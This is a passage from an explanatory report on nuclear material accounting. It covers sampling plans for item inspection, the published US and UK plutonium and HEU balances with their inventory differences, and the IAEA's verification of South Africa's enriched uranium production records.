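At least part of the remaining 59 kg may well be systematic error. Ehinger and Johnson note that studies of Tokai's records found biases specific to each type of reactor that had supplied fuel. A reactor calculation that is slightly too high will be too high for every shipment, so the differences add up over the years.

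The IAEA said in January 2003 that it remained confident nobody had diverted material, as UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported. The material balance alone could hardly support that confidence, since 59 kg is more than seven significant quantities. The agency also had seals, cameras and years of inspections, with an inspector on every shift when the plant was running. A military plant that ran for 25 years without inspectors could have the same 59 kg discrepancy and none of this other evidence. Even at Tokai, the final figures took until 2003, although the IAEA and Japan had agreed in 1996 on random sampling of the waste.

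### Item accounting

Much of this difficulty disappears when the material is in separate, identifiable items. If the records list 1,000 numbered cans in a store, measurement error cannot explain a count of 999. For areas that hold only items, the IAEA expects a MUF of zero and investigates any other value, though the cause may just be a mistake in the records.

The operator gives inspectors a list of every item, with its serial number, location and declared contents. Inspectors count the items and check their serial numbers against the list. They also examine the seals, which should show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit. Then they measure the contents of some items chosen at random, since a container with the right number and a seal that looks intact may still be empty.

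Serial numbers also stop an operator from showing the same can twice. If two stores hold identical unmarked cans, the operator could drive some from one to the other between visits. The IAEA sometimes inspects related sites at the same time to prevent such borrowing.

Sealing a can does not improve the original measurement. If the operator overstated the plutonium by 1 percent when filling it, that error stays on the list for as long as the can stays shut. Item accounting works best for things that matter as whole objects, so it also suits AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run large AI models.

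### How many items to check

Measuring every can is slow, so inspectors usually check a sample. Suppose a list has N items and d of them are missing or false. Inspectors pick n at random. Each false item has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping selection, so the chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If inspectors will accept a chance b of missing them all, they can solve for n:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

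Consider 1,000 cans with 0.8 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who wants a significant quantity, 8 kg, has to empty ten of them, so N = 1,000 and d = 10. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one empty can, b is 0.05:

n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)) ≈ 259

Inspectors need to check only about a quarter of the cans, because finding any one of the ten is enough to show that the list is false.

Krieger and Burr explain in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation for Attribute Testing* that the formula is an approximation. The error here is tiny; an exact calculation gives 258.

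The answer depends heavily on how much each can holds and how sure inspectors want to be. The IAEA commonly plans for a 20, 50 or 90 percent chance of detection. For a list of 1,000 cans, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Chance of finding at least one false can | 10 false (0.8 kg each) | 4 false (2 kg each) | 1 false (8 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23 | 55 | 200 |
| 50% | 67 | 160 | 500 |
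| 90% | 206 | 438 | 900 |
| 95% | 259 | 528 | 950 |

Longer lists make small deceptions harder to find. If 1 percent of a 100,000-item list is false, inspectors need about 300 checks for a 95 percent chance of finding a false item. If only ten items are false, they need almost 26,000.

The calculation also assumes that every item holds the same amount, which *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* questions. If the average can holds 0.8 kg but a few hold 1.6 kg, someone could remove 8 kg by emptying five of the fuller cans. Inspectors would then need 451 checks instead of 259.

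A third assumption is that a check always detects a false item. A simple radiation detector may be enough to identify an empty can, but it might miss the removal of a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 cans, which also adds up to 8 kg. Detecting that takes a more precise measurement, but because there are 100 false cans to find, inspectors need to measure only about 30. They can therefore combine many quick checks with a few careful ones.

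### Items that are not on the list

All of these probabilities apply only to items on the list. If the operator filled 1,010 cans and listed 1,000, inspectors could measure every listed can, find each one exactly as declared, and learn nothing about the other ten. Raising the detection probability from 95 to 100 percent would not help, because the unlisted cans have no chance of being selected.

Inspectors can partly make up for this by choosing a can in the storeroom and looking for its number on the list, which may reveal unlisted cans in any room they can enter. Gaps in the serial numbers may also point to hidden cans, unless the operator numbered those cans separately or not at all. To detect cans kept elsewhere, inspectors have to estimate how much plutonium the plant made and how many cans it would have filled, which reintroduces the errors of bulk accounting.

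## A state's own accounts: the United States and Britain

A government can add up its own production more easily than a foreign inspector can, because it owns the plants, can open its secret files and can question the people who ran the processes. The United States and Britain have both published accounts of their military material, although no treaty required them to, and neither could make the figures add up exactly.

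### Drawing up the balance

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium: The First 50 Years* (1996) covers the plutonium that the American government made, acquired and used from 1944 to September 1994. Nearly all the data came from the national accounting database. Tracking the plutonium typically involved hundreds of thousands of transactions a year, but many records survive only as summaries, especially those from before 1969, when the accounting system was first automated. Staff used old reports and memoranda where the database had no data.

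The department counted 111.4 tonnes acquired, of which 103.4 came from its production reactors and most of the rest from Britain. It then subtracted what had gone into explosions, waste and other reactors, been transferred, or decayed. That should have left 102.3 tonnes, but the measured stock was 99.5. The 2.8-tonne shortfall is the inventory difference, the American term for MUF.

The production figure is less reliable than it looks. Staff first calculated production from the operation of the reactors, and the U.S. Department of Energy later adjusted the figures for some years to match what the separation plants had recovered. At Tokai, a similar disagreement between calculated and recovered plutonium appeared in the accounts as a 206 kg shortfall. After an adjustment like the American one, plutonium that disappeared between the reactor and the first measurement would lower the recorded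 production and would not appear in the inventory difference.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium: Striking a Balance* (2001) gives the same kind of account for HEU from 1945 to September 1996. The account balances only in uranium-235. In total uranium, the country had 740.7 tonnes of HEU, 9.6 tonnes more than the 731.1 tonnes calculated from the records. The report attributes the difference to blending at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee, where workers mixed HEU with less enriched uranium, which adds a lot of uranium but little uranium-235. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the blending records from before 1976 were not available.

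Britain attempted a less complete account than the United States. In *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, published in 2000, the Ministry of Defence tracked plutonium entering and leaving Aldermaston, the site that makes the nuclear parts of British warheads, up to March 1999. It did not try to reconstruct how much plutonium the reactors had made, because nobody had kept consolidated records and the available reprocessing records were not detailed enough. The account also leaves out 4.1 tonnes of defence plutonium that never went to Aldermaston.

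The table gives these accounts in tonnes, together with the American plutonium update that followed in 2012. The HEU column counts only uranium-235.

| | US plutonium, to 1994 | US plutonium, to 2009 | US HEU, to 1996 | Aldermaston plutonium, to 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total acquired | 111.4 | 111.7 | 864.4 | 16.83 |
| Tests and wartime use | 3.4 | 3.4 | 31.9, including naval reactors | 0.20 |
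| Waste | 3.4 | 7.8 | 4.9 | 0.07 |
| Decay | 0.4 | 0.5 | not listed | not listed |
| Consumed in other reactors | 1.2 | 1.3 | 56.2 | not listed |
| Transfers out | 0.8 | 1.0 | partly secret | 13.34 |
| Returned to enrichment or diluted | none | none | 115.7 | none |
| Secret transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 | secret | not listed |
| Stock on hand | 99.5 | 95.4 | 620.3 | 3.51 |
| Inventory difference | 2.8 missing | 2.4 missing | 3.2 missing | 0.29 surplus |
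| As a share of total acquired | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| In significant quantities | 350 | 300 | 128 | 36 |

### Reading the totals

The United States and Britain use opposite sign conventions in their accounts. A positive difference in the American HEU account is an apparent loss, while in the British account it means that the store holds more material than expected from the records.

An exact match can also be misleading. The U.S. Department of Energy calculated an HEU stock of 620.3 tonnes of uranium-235 and reported an actual stock of the same size. The two figures agree only because the department had already entered the missing 3.2 tonnes as a removal, in the same column as tests and waste. The British accountants entered their surplus as an acquisition, so both sides of the account came to 17.12 tonnes.

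National totals also hide what happened at individual sites. Y-12 was short by 1,017 kg of uranium-235, but a 422 kg surplus at the Savannah River site in South Carolina offsets part of that shortfall in the national figure. About half of the 3.2 tonnes arose at private companies, mostly makers of reactor fuel. The largest commercial shortfall was 345 kg, nearly 14 significant quantities, at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation's plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The U.S. Department of Energy excluded the differences inside the gaseous diffusion plants from the HEU total because it had no practical way to separate the small HEU portion from the rest of the uranium in the equipment.

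The percentages depend on the denominator. Aldermaston sent 3.9 tonnes of plutonium in residues back to the Sellafield reprocessing site, which recovered plutonium from them and returned it. The 16.83 tonnes acquired therefore includes some plutonium counted more than once. As a share of the 3.51 tonnes in stock, the British surplus is about 8 percent.

### The official explanations

In its chapter on removals, the U.S. Department of Energy lists seven causes for the plutonium difference. Four are measurement problems: hold-up in equipment, material too varied to measure well, statistical scatter, and a lack of suitable instruments. The others are poorly measured waste, spills, and mistakes in recording, reporting or rounding. The department explains the HEU difference similarly but gives more weight to small systematic errors that add up over decades.

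The timing supports this account. About 68 percent of the plutonium difference arose before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were worse. The sites that handled the most material also had the largest differences, as one would expect from measurement error. But one would expect the same pattern if somebody had removed material, since those sites had the most to take and controls were weakest in the early years.

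The department also argues that a difference is less likely to be malicious if investigators find no sign of a security breach. That is reasonable for theft by an employee, but it has no bearing on whether a government has kept material off its own books, because the government would be investigating itself.

In Britain the main explanation for the inventory difference is poor records. The original documents for early transfers from Sellafield were destroyed, although the site's annual accounts preserve the amounts, and the paperwork from other sites was incomplete or missing. The ministry has high confidence in the figures for the 1980s and 1990s and less in those from before the mid-1960s. A few early records don't identify the source of plutonium deliveries totalling 0.37 tonnes, which is more than the whole inventory difference.

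The 290 kg surplus makes it harder to show that the records are complete. Either measurement errors add up to that amount, or Aldermaston received plutonium for which no record survives, or it sent out less than its records show. The ministry thinks missing and poor records are the likely explanation. If 290 kg could arrive without leaving a record, other plutonium could have arrived and left unrecorded too.

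Some errors are made by the people who compile the accounts. In 1994 the U.S. Department of Energy gave total American HEU production as 994 tonnes, and in its 2001 report it raised the figure to 1,045.4 tonnes. The correction is many times larger than the inventory difference. The department had also published a cumulative surplus of 43 kg for an enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, but that figure covered only 1987. The correct cumulative figure was a shortfall of 113 kg.

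### How the plutonium gap shrank

The U.S. Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012) reports an inventory difference of 2.4 tonnes, down from 2.8. The difference fell because workers cleaning out old buildings recovered 0.3 tonnes while closing Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that had processed plutonium, and 0.1 tonnes at Hanford, the production site in Washington State. This is good evidence for the official explanation, because the accounts had missed plutonium that was still at the sites.

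The larger revision concerns waste that Rocky Flats produced between 1954 and 1970 and sent to Idaho for burial. Rocky Flats had recorded 332.5 kg of plutonium in this waste. A joint study by the two sites raised the estimate to 1,101.2 kg, because staff in the 1950s and 1960s had very limited means of measuring what was in the containers. The estimate for 1961 alone rose from 5.4 kg to 64.3 kg. The study dates from August 1995, but the first plutonium report, published six months later, still used the old figures.

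The extra 769 kg would account for most of the 0.9 tonnes still missing at Rocky Flats. However, the department did not add it to the waste column, so the published difference remains 2.4 tonnes. Adding it would reduce the difference to about 1.6 tonnes, or 200 significant quantities. The close match at Rocky Flats is encouraging, but the new estimate is based on site information and calculation, and the department warns that its waste figures have a wide margin of uncertainty.

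U.S. officials keep two sets of figures for plutonium in waste. The material balance records what each site wrote off, which came to 7.8 tonnes by 2009. Separate estimates, made for environmental and safety reasons, put the amount in the waste at 9.7 tonnes. A little of the waste came from outside the government's stock, but the gap of 1.9 tonnes is large enough to account for much of the inventory difference. Hanford had a similar gap in 1974, when a new waste estimate came out 0.4 tonnes above the write-offs. The U.S. Department of Energy could not tell from the site's records whether someone had counted plutonium twice or left it out of the write-offs.

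Before the update appeared, the Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium wastes from the US nuclear weapons complex* also used waste data to give a preliminary outside estimate of 12.7 tonnes of plutonium discarded by 2009. That is 4.9 tonnes more than the sites wrote off, an excess about twice the size of the inventory difference. If the estimate is right, the United States probably made more plutonium than it recorded. Even if it is too high, the disagreement between the two estimates shows that the amount of plutonium in waste is too uncertain to explain a gap of 2.4 tonnes.

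Waste also explains most of the fall in the stock, from 99.5 tonnes to 95.4. The department reclassified as waste residues that it had planned to recover, and sent most of them to an underground repository in New Mexico. This moved several tonnes out of the strictest accounting without affecting the inventory difference.

### What the governments withheld

The American plutonium balance leaves out material sent abroad under military agreements and any losses by the Department of Defense. The British figures give some idea of what such transfers may involve. They list 0.47 tonnes received from the United States and 0.47 tonnes sent there, apart from the better-known barter deals. The American account also gives a single figure for plutonium in the weapons stockpile and at Pantex, the Texas plant that dismantles warheads, so the amount in weapons stays secret.

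In January 2005 the U.S. Department of Energy refused to release any of the HEU report, which Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. He appealed and won in part, and the department wrote to him about the outcome in February 2006 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2006). The public version combines the uranium used in tests with the uranium burned in naval reactors. It also omits the total sent to Britain for military purposes and the size of the "classified transactions", which added to the stock.

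Readers can still work out some of the deleted information from the published figures. Subtracting every published removal and the stock from the 864.4 tonnes acquired leaves 32.2 tonnes of uranium-235, which must equal all foreign transfers minus the secret additions. Civil exports were 18.6 tonnes, so military transfers to Britain exceeded the secret additions by about 13.6 tonnes. But outsiders cannot check the military transfers and the secret additions separately, and an error in one could mask an error in the other.

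Britain's defence ministry refused to give the isotopic composition of its plutonium, according to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament. The composition would indicate how long the fuel had stayed in the reactors, which an analyst would need to know to test the production figures. The ministry had kept its reactor-grade plutonium out of safeguards for a similar reason, to stop outsiders from calculating how much weapon-grade plutonium the same reactors had made.

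A second British account, the Ministry of Defence's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006), covers the HEU used in defence programmes. The defence secretary had already told Parliament that the ministry owned 21.9 tonnes, according to Hansard (2002).

### Who checked the figures

The governments mostly checked their own accounts. The U.S. Department of Energy audits its contractors, and its headquarters reviews their inventory differences. For the HEU report, the department arranged peer review of the method and the finished text. Auditors working for Congress looked at particular topics. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1997), for example, examined how officials had divided the 99.5 tonnes between national security needs and excess, not whether the total should have been 102.3 tonnes. In Britain, ministry staff carried out the review with help from the nuclear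 sites.

Publication lets outsiders catch some mistakes. The 1996 report lists 0.7 tonnes of plutonium sent to foreign countries and 0.1 tonnes to American industry, but the 2012 table reverses the two figures. The 1996 report's breakdown by country adds up to about 0.75 tonnes, so the 2012 table is almost certainly wrong, though its total is unaffected.

The two countries' records also provide a check on each other. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain sent plutonium to the United States in exchange for HEU and tritium. The United States reported receiving 5,366 kg, and Britain reported sending 5.37 tonnes. Because the governments coordinated their release, the figures are not fully independent, but their agreement is still better evidence than one country's figure alone. This check is not possible for plutonium that never left the country.

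### Good bookkeeping and hundreds of bombs

Leaving 2.5 percent of the plutonium unaccounted for is a respectable result for a programme that began in wartime and ran for fifty years. Most of the gap dates from the years when the instruments were worst, and workers found part of the missing plutonium when they emptied the buildings. These accounts give no sign that either government was hiding material. The British government called its result "strong corroboration" of the stock it had declared.

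Yet 2.8 tonnes is also 350 significant quantities. Eighty kilograms of plutonium, enough for about ten bombs, is less than 3 percent of the inventory difference, so no reader of the accounts could notice if the United States had set that much aside. The difference is also not an upper limit on what could have been set aside, since it leaves out unrecorded plutonium.

How much a hidden 80 kg would matter depends on how many weapons the state still has. It would add almost nothing to the American arsenal, which together with Pantex held 66 tonnes in 1994. If every state had supposedly disarmed, the same 80 kg would be the largest arsenal in the world. The ministry seems to have understood this when it warned, in its summary report *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, against overestimating what historical accounting could contribute to verifying disarmament. It did not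 believe that any nuclear-armed state would ever account for all its material without possibility of error or doubt. It still thought the work worthwhile as a test of whether declared stocks fit declared production and as a sign of good faith, and these accounts can support little more than that.

### The other nuclear-armed states

The American and British governments both hoped to encourage other states to publish their own accounts, without much success. Russia, China, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have published no comparable history of their military production, although North Korea has given figures to inspectors and negotiators. The public totals for all seven are outside estimates.

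The United States has since released newer stock figures, but with less historical detail. Kearney (2016) reports a White House announcement that American HEU had fallen from 740.7 tonnes in 1996 to 585.6 tonnes in 2013, and notes that figures released in 2006 had already disclosed most of the fall. Neither country seems to have published a successor to its military account in 2025 or 2026.

Recent British figures cover civil material. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom* lists about 141 tonnes at the end of 2024. ONR's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2024/25* reports an apparent gain of 1.1 kg of plutonium at Sellafield. That is far better than anything in the historical accounts, but nearly all of the civil plutonium was in storage rather than moving through a plant.

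Access to the older military records has worsened. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Review of nuclear archive records* (2021), officials withdrew some historic nuclear weapons files from general access at the National Archives while they reassessed them, and the review was still under way in October 2025. Historians testing the 2000 account may therefore have fewer documents than when the ministry published it.

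## Auditing plant records: South Africa, 1991 to 2010

The American and British governments compiled the accounts of their own production, whereas in South Africa outside inspectors examined the operating records of a weapons programme that had ended. They could do this because South Africa had dismantled its six nuclear weapons and joined the NPT, and because its engineers had kept records they were not required to keep.

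### Dismantling before the inspectors came

South Africa made all its highly enriched uranium (HEU) in one pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria, next to the Pelindaba nuclear research centre. The plant separated isotopes by blowing a mixture of uranium hexafluoride gas and hydrogen through stationary tubes in a fast spiral. Its first stages started up at the end of 1974, the full plant began operating in March 1977, and the first HEU came out in January 1978. When the government decided to stop building nuclear weapons in November 1989, it had six complete devices and the HEU core of a seventh, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

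President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of South Africa's nuclear weapons in writing on 26 February 1990. Stumpf, who headed the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), the state body that ran the enrichment plant, chaired the committee in charge (Stumpf 1995). Work on the first device began in July 1990. Armscor, the state arms company, melted down the cores and returned the metal to the AEC, which received the last of it during the night of 5 to 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September. On 30 October it filed its initial report, covering its stocks as of 30 September.

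The report listed hundreds of kilograms of HEU but did not mention weapons. Stumpf argues that South Africa had no duty to mention them, because the treaty's obligations apply only from the day a state joins. He is right about the law, but the HEU was hard to explain without a weapons program. A former inspector recalls in the PNNL transcript that nobody would have made so much just to fuel SAFARI, the country's research reactor.

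When the inspectors arrived in November 1991, the weapons material was stored as metal ingots in a safe. They could weigh the ingots, but they also had to work out how much metal there should have been.

### What the inspectors asked for

The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes the first nine months of work. South Africa began by offering the operating records of the pilot plant. The team did not consider this enough, and the AEC agreed to provide more:

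- the pilot plant's accounting records, and its electricity use from 1980 onwards
- the earlier records of the semi-commercial plant, a larger plant that made LEU for the Koeberg nuclear power station
- the past movements of all nuclear material, including imports
- the yearly MUF figures that the AEC had calculated for its own financial control

The pilot plant's records included registers of feed and product, and logs of which stages were available and how they were running. Many went back to the mid-1970s. If South Africa had kept only the required five years of records, the inspectors would have had none from before late 1986. By then the plant had been producing HEU, on and off, for more than eight years.

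The plant records were too extensive to read in full, so the team checked a random selection for consistency, then studied the periods when production had risen or fallen.

Different kinds of plant record can be checked against one another because, to make more HEU, a plant has to run its stages for longer, take in more feed and use more power. Anyone hiding a few months of production would have had to change all those records to match. The team found that the records agreed with one another and with the declared output. However, the electricity figures start too late to cover 1978 and 1979, when the plant made the HEU for the first device.

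The team also had a standing invitation, according to Stumpf, to visit sites "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason". By August 1992 inspectors had seen the enrichment plants, the abandoned centrifuge laboratories, a uranium ore plant and the national waste repository. They had also asked to see two places that the agency had chosen itself.

One was Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert. The team saw a corrugated metal building there, which their hosts said was a store and workshop, and found no evidence of a nuclear test. No test had taken place, but South Africa had dug two shafts there for nuclear tests, and Stumpf later disclosed that a corrugated iron shed was built over one of them in 1987. This was probably the building the team saw. The other was Building 5000 at Pelindaba, which the AEC described as a disused facility for reactor experiments. Kelley (2020), in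 *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, counts Pelindaba among the main sites where scientists developed the first weapons.

In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. On 24 March 1993, de Klerk told parliament about the nuclear weapons South Africa had built.

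Inspectors then visited the Circle, the Armscor site about 15 km from Pelindaba where most of the weapons had been built and stored. South Africa had not listed the site and did not have to, because Armscor had removed the HEU and decontaminated the buildings before the safeguards agreement took effect. The 1992 finding therefore remained correct after the disclosure. But the finding was narrow, since a state could satisfy it without mentioning a weapons factory that it had emptied before the agreement took effect.

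### Whether the logs were genuine

The audit relied on South Africa's own records, so the team needed to know that nobody had fabricated them for the inspectors. South Africa would not let the records leave the country, but it let inspectors take some samples. In the PNNL transcript, former inspectors recall giving pages to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which estimated the pages' age from the ink and other features. The agencies' estimates all matched the dates on the pages. The inspectors say this was the first time the IAEA had tested the authenticity of a state's records.

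Rich, the inspector who studied the enrichment plant, never doubted the records. As he read them, he came to recognise the habits of individual operators, which he did not think anyone could fake.

Dating the ink would expose logs forged in 1990, but it cannot show that an operator recorded the truth in 1982. Operators had little apparent reason to lie then, because the plant was closed to inspectors, the government was not seriously considering the NPT, and managers needed accurate readings to run the process. It is more plausible that officials withheld some records. Ink dating cannot detect that, and the best protection is to compare the different sets of records with one another.

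### Why the depleted uranium was the weak point

The team first tried to balance the uranium-235 in the pilot plant's feed against the uranium-235 in its HEU, LEU and tails, but the figures did not match. The IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" without giving its size or direction. It also reported a discrepancy at the semi-commercial plant.

It suggested that the AEC's accounting for the tails might be the cause. The AEC had measured its enriched uranium about as well as safeguards required at the time, but it had no formal programme for controlling the quality of its tails measurements because managers considered depleted uranium almost worthless. PNNL records Rich's account that they simply hauled it away.

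Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, reports that operators filled each tails storage cylinder in layers, usually five or six. The uranium-235 content of the tails varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent over the years, and nobody mixed the contents of a cylinder afterwards, so a sample from one layer might not represent the rest. Cochran reports about 600 cylinders, whereas Stumpf reports more than 270.

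The team received the AEC's own MUF figures but left them out of its evaluation. The AEC's staff had lacked instruments to measure the uranium held up in the equipment, and its managers had been unwilling to stop production to drain it.

### Cochran's calculation

Cochran worked at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. South Africa had not published how much HEU it had made, so he tried to work it out from the few figures Stumpf had released and one figure from sources he does not name.

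| Quantity | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Average uranium-235 content of the tails | 0.456% | Official |
| Standard deviation of that average | 0.071 percentage points | Official |
| Uncertainty in the uranium-235 in HEU (two standard deviations) | 526 kg | Official |
| Mass of the tails | 370,643 kg | Unnamed sources |
| Upper limit on the discrepancy | 105 kg | Follows from an official statement |
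| Lower limit on the discrepancy | 88 kg | Cochran's inference |

The main part of the calculation is short:

Uranium-235 in the tails: 370,643 × 0.00456 ≈ 1,690 kg

One standard deviation: 370,643 × 0.00071 ≈ 263 kg

Two standard deviations: 2 × 263 = 526 kg

The result matches the official uncertainty, which suggests that the unofficial figure for the mass of the tails was about right. The tails held more than twice as much uranium-235 as the HEU, so a modest percentage error in the estimate for the tails led to a very large error in the estimate for the HEU.

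Cochran's only evidence for the size of the discrepancy was the AEC's remark that 526 kg was more than five times the "actual discrepancy", which must therefore have been below 105 kg. He assumed that the AEC would have said "six times" if it could, which gives a minimum of 88 kg, though he admits in a note that the true figure might be lower. He also inferred that South Africa had shown inspectors less HEU than the balance predicted, because reports of efforts to reconcile the figures made sense only in that case.

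A gap of 88 to 105 kg of uranium-235 is about four significant quantities, but it is less than half a standard deviation, so measurement error could easily produce it. If the tails contained about 0.48 percent uranium-235 instead of 0.456 percent, there would be no gap. South Africa said the missing uranium-235 was in the tails, and it may well have been.

But almost any declaration would have passed this test. The smallest loss that such a balance could have detected with 95 percent probability was 3.3 standard deviations, or roughly 870 kg of uranium-235, which is more than was in all the HEU the plant ever made. This calculation supports Rich's statement to PNNL that "you couldn't do any U235 balance".

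Cochran wanted someone to measure the tails more accurately, which South Africa had offered to do. He warned that a better measurement could increase the discrepancy as easily as reduce it.

### How much HEU the plant made

Cochran estimated production from the tails. He first subtracted about 37,000 kg for the two start-up periods, when the plant discharged tails but made no product. He then divided the rest among the plant's products by the number of months it had spent on each, which gave 843 kg of HEU at 90 percent enrichment. After subtracting the discrepancy, he estimated that South Africa had reported 735 kg, give or take 53 kg.

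Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, puts total production at about 990 kg, with an average enrichment of only 68 percent because technical problems at the plant kept much of its output below weapon grade. This total contains 677 kg of uranium-235, enough for about 750 kg of HEU at 90 percent enrichment. Cochran's estimate, including the reactor fuel he counted separately, comes to about 775 kg on the same basis. The two categories don't match exactly, but the agreement is good for a calculation that began with the waste.

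Albright also shows where the HEU went. The weapons programme received 478 kg, and the seven cores contained 385 kg of it, or 55 kg each. About 213 kg went to the SAFARI fuel programme. The AEC blended another 169 kg into less enriched uranium to make fuel for Koeberg. That material no longer existed as HEU, so inspectors could confirm its use only through the records and the resulting LEU.

According to Albright, South Africa stated in 1991 that the plant had produced about 921 kg. The other 70 kg or so emerged later, as staff recovered, identified or measured material left after the plant closed. At the 42 percent average that Albright gives for this category, it contained about 30 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. South Africa was cooperative and had detailed records, but it had not known how much HEU was in its scrap, filters and cold traps (chilled vessels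 that catch uranium from the gas). There is no sign that anyone had hidden the material.

### Rebuilding fifteen years of operation

Since the tails could not settle the matter, the team also estimated how much HEU the plant could have made, given how it had actually run. Rich and his colleagues used hand calculators to reconstruct 15 years of operation from the logs. Rich told PNNL that he gave his estimate before he knew what South Africa had declared. This was a good precaution, because someone who knows the expected answer may stop looking for mistakes once the estimate matches it.

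Shutdowns greatly reduced output because an enrichment plant has to run for months before its last stages contain HEU. This plant produced none for the first ten months after full operation began in 1977. In August 1979 the uranium hexafluoride reacted violently with the hydrogen and stopped the plant. It restarted in April 1980 but produced no more HEU until July 1981. By Cochran's count, the plant made HEU in only about 115 of the 155 months between March 1977 and its closure in February 1990. An estimate based only on the plant's opening and closing dates would therefore have been far too high.

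Chemical losses reduced the output further, because some of the gas reacted inside the plant and turned into solids even in normal operation. The AEC gave the team technical reports from the plant's lifetime on losses specific to its gas mixture and construction materials. According to Albright's figures, 144 kg of the 990 kg of HEU left the plant in filters and 93 kg as powder, together almost a quarter of the total.

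The same work helped with the uranium-235 balance. Team members made four more visits after September 1992, questioned AEC staff and re-examined the records of particular operating periods and the shutdowns between them. According to the IAEA, the explanations they obtained substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy, but the agency did not publish a breakdown. Presumably some of the missing uranium-235 had been lost during accidents and shutdowns or had stuck inside the equipment.

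Cochran's figures also indicate how much falsification it would have taken to hide a bomb's worth of material. The plant made an average of 7.7 kg of 90 percent HEU per month when it was producing weapons material, so hiding 28 kg, one significant quantity, would have meant disguising less than four months of work. In the second half of 1986, when it was supposedly making LEU for Koeberg test fuel, the plant could have made 46 kg of HEU instead. It could also have made around 20 kg between November 1989, when the IAEA was told that HEU production ended, and 1 February 1990, the end date Cochran uses. Because the estimate depended on the logs being authentic, it was worth having their ink dated.

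It also assumed that the plant had run on natural uranium. By the standard formula for enrichment work, making 90 percent HEU from 3.25 percent LEU takes about 40 percent of the work needed to make it from natural uranium. The same plant could therefore, in principle, have made more than twice as much HEU in the same running time if it had been fed LEU. South Africa had imported LEU in 1981 without safeguards, officially for Koeberg. The IAEA team analysed samples and found no evidence that this LEU had gone into the enrichment plants. The capacity estimate depends on that finding, which received little attention.

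### What "reasonable to conclude" claims

In September 1993 the IAEA announced that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the pilot plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with its feed, and that the amount of HEU the plant could have made was consistent with the amount declared.

"Consistent" means that the declared amount fell within the range the team considered plausible. The agency did not say how wide that range was or how much of the discrepancy remained. If the discrepancy was initially about 100 kg, a substantial reduction might have left 10 kg or 50 kg, and 50 kg is two significant quantities. The agency did not claim that every kilogram was accounted for, and the data would not have supported that claim.

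The result on production capacity is more valuable because it does not depend on the tails and puts a rough ceiling on what South Africa could have hidden. But it also has a margin of error, and a 5 percent error in the estimated output would be 34 kg of uranium-235.

The weapons programme provided another check. Kelley, who examined the weapon designs for the IAEA in 1993, explains that about a dozen people worked on the material balance, while inspectors separately checked whether the weapons programme fitted those findings. They compared Armscor's dismantling records with the AEC's accounts and concluded that all the HEU supplied for weapons had been returned before safeguards began. They also matched the numbers on surviving weapon parts to the logbooks recording how each device was built. To secretly keep enough HEU for another weapon, South Africa would have had to remove it from both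 Armscor's and the AEC's records.

This check was also incomplete, because on 17 March 1993 De Klerk had ordered staff to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament about the programme. The inspectors had to work with the surviving records, which did not show, for example, how Armscor had taken apart the demonstration device, the first that South Africa completed with HEU.

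In 2014, Sokolski's *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* described a continuing debate between analysts who trusted the South African officials and others who still worried about the discrepancies. The published evidence can't settle the debate, but concealment looks unlikely. The error in the tails was much larger than needed to explain the gap, and the capacity estimate, which didn't rely on the tails, supported the declaration.

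### What depended on cooperation

von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three IAEA officials writing in 1995, noted that the task had required extensive help from South Africa to get into closed plants and operating archives. PNNL records Rich going further. Without the plant's staff, and the scientists who had struggled with the gas reactions, he thought the team would have had no chance.

The inspectors relied largely on the people who had run the plant to explain why it had underperformed. An official who wanted to hide HEU would also have blamed breakdowns and chemical losses. The old technical reports and the uranium in the filters made the explanation more credible, because neither depended on what the staff remembered or chose to say in 1992.

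South Africa's one refusal was to name the suppliers of the natural, depleted and low enriched uranium that the AEC had imported without safeguards, so the IAEA team never saw the shipping documents. Kelley explains that people and companies still in South Africa might have faced prosecution for breaking sanctions. He says the restriction seemed reasonable at the time and did not prevent inspectors from resolving the case.

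That may be true of the weapons, but it is less convincing for the uranium balance. Some of the pilot plant's feed came from abroad until 1979, and a supplier's paperwork would have been rare evidence from outside the South African system. Ten extra tonnes of natural uranium, less than 3 percent of the total feed implied by Cochran's figures, would have been enough for about 28 kg of HEU at the plant's average tails content. The operating logs would still have limited estimates of how much extra uranium the plant could have processed, so the missing documents weaken the case for completeness but do not defeat it.

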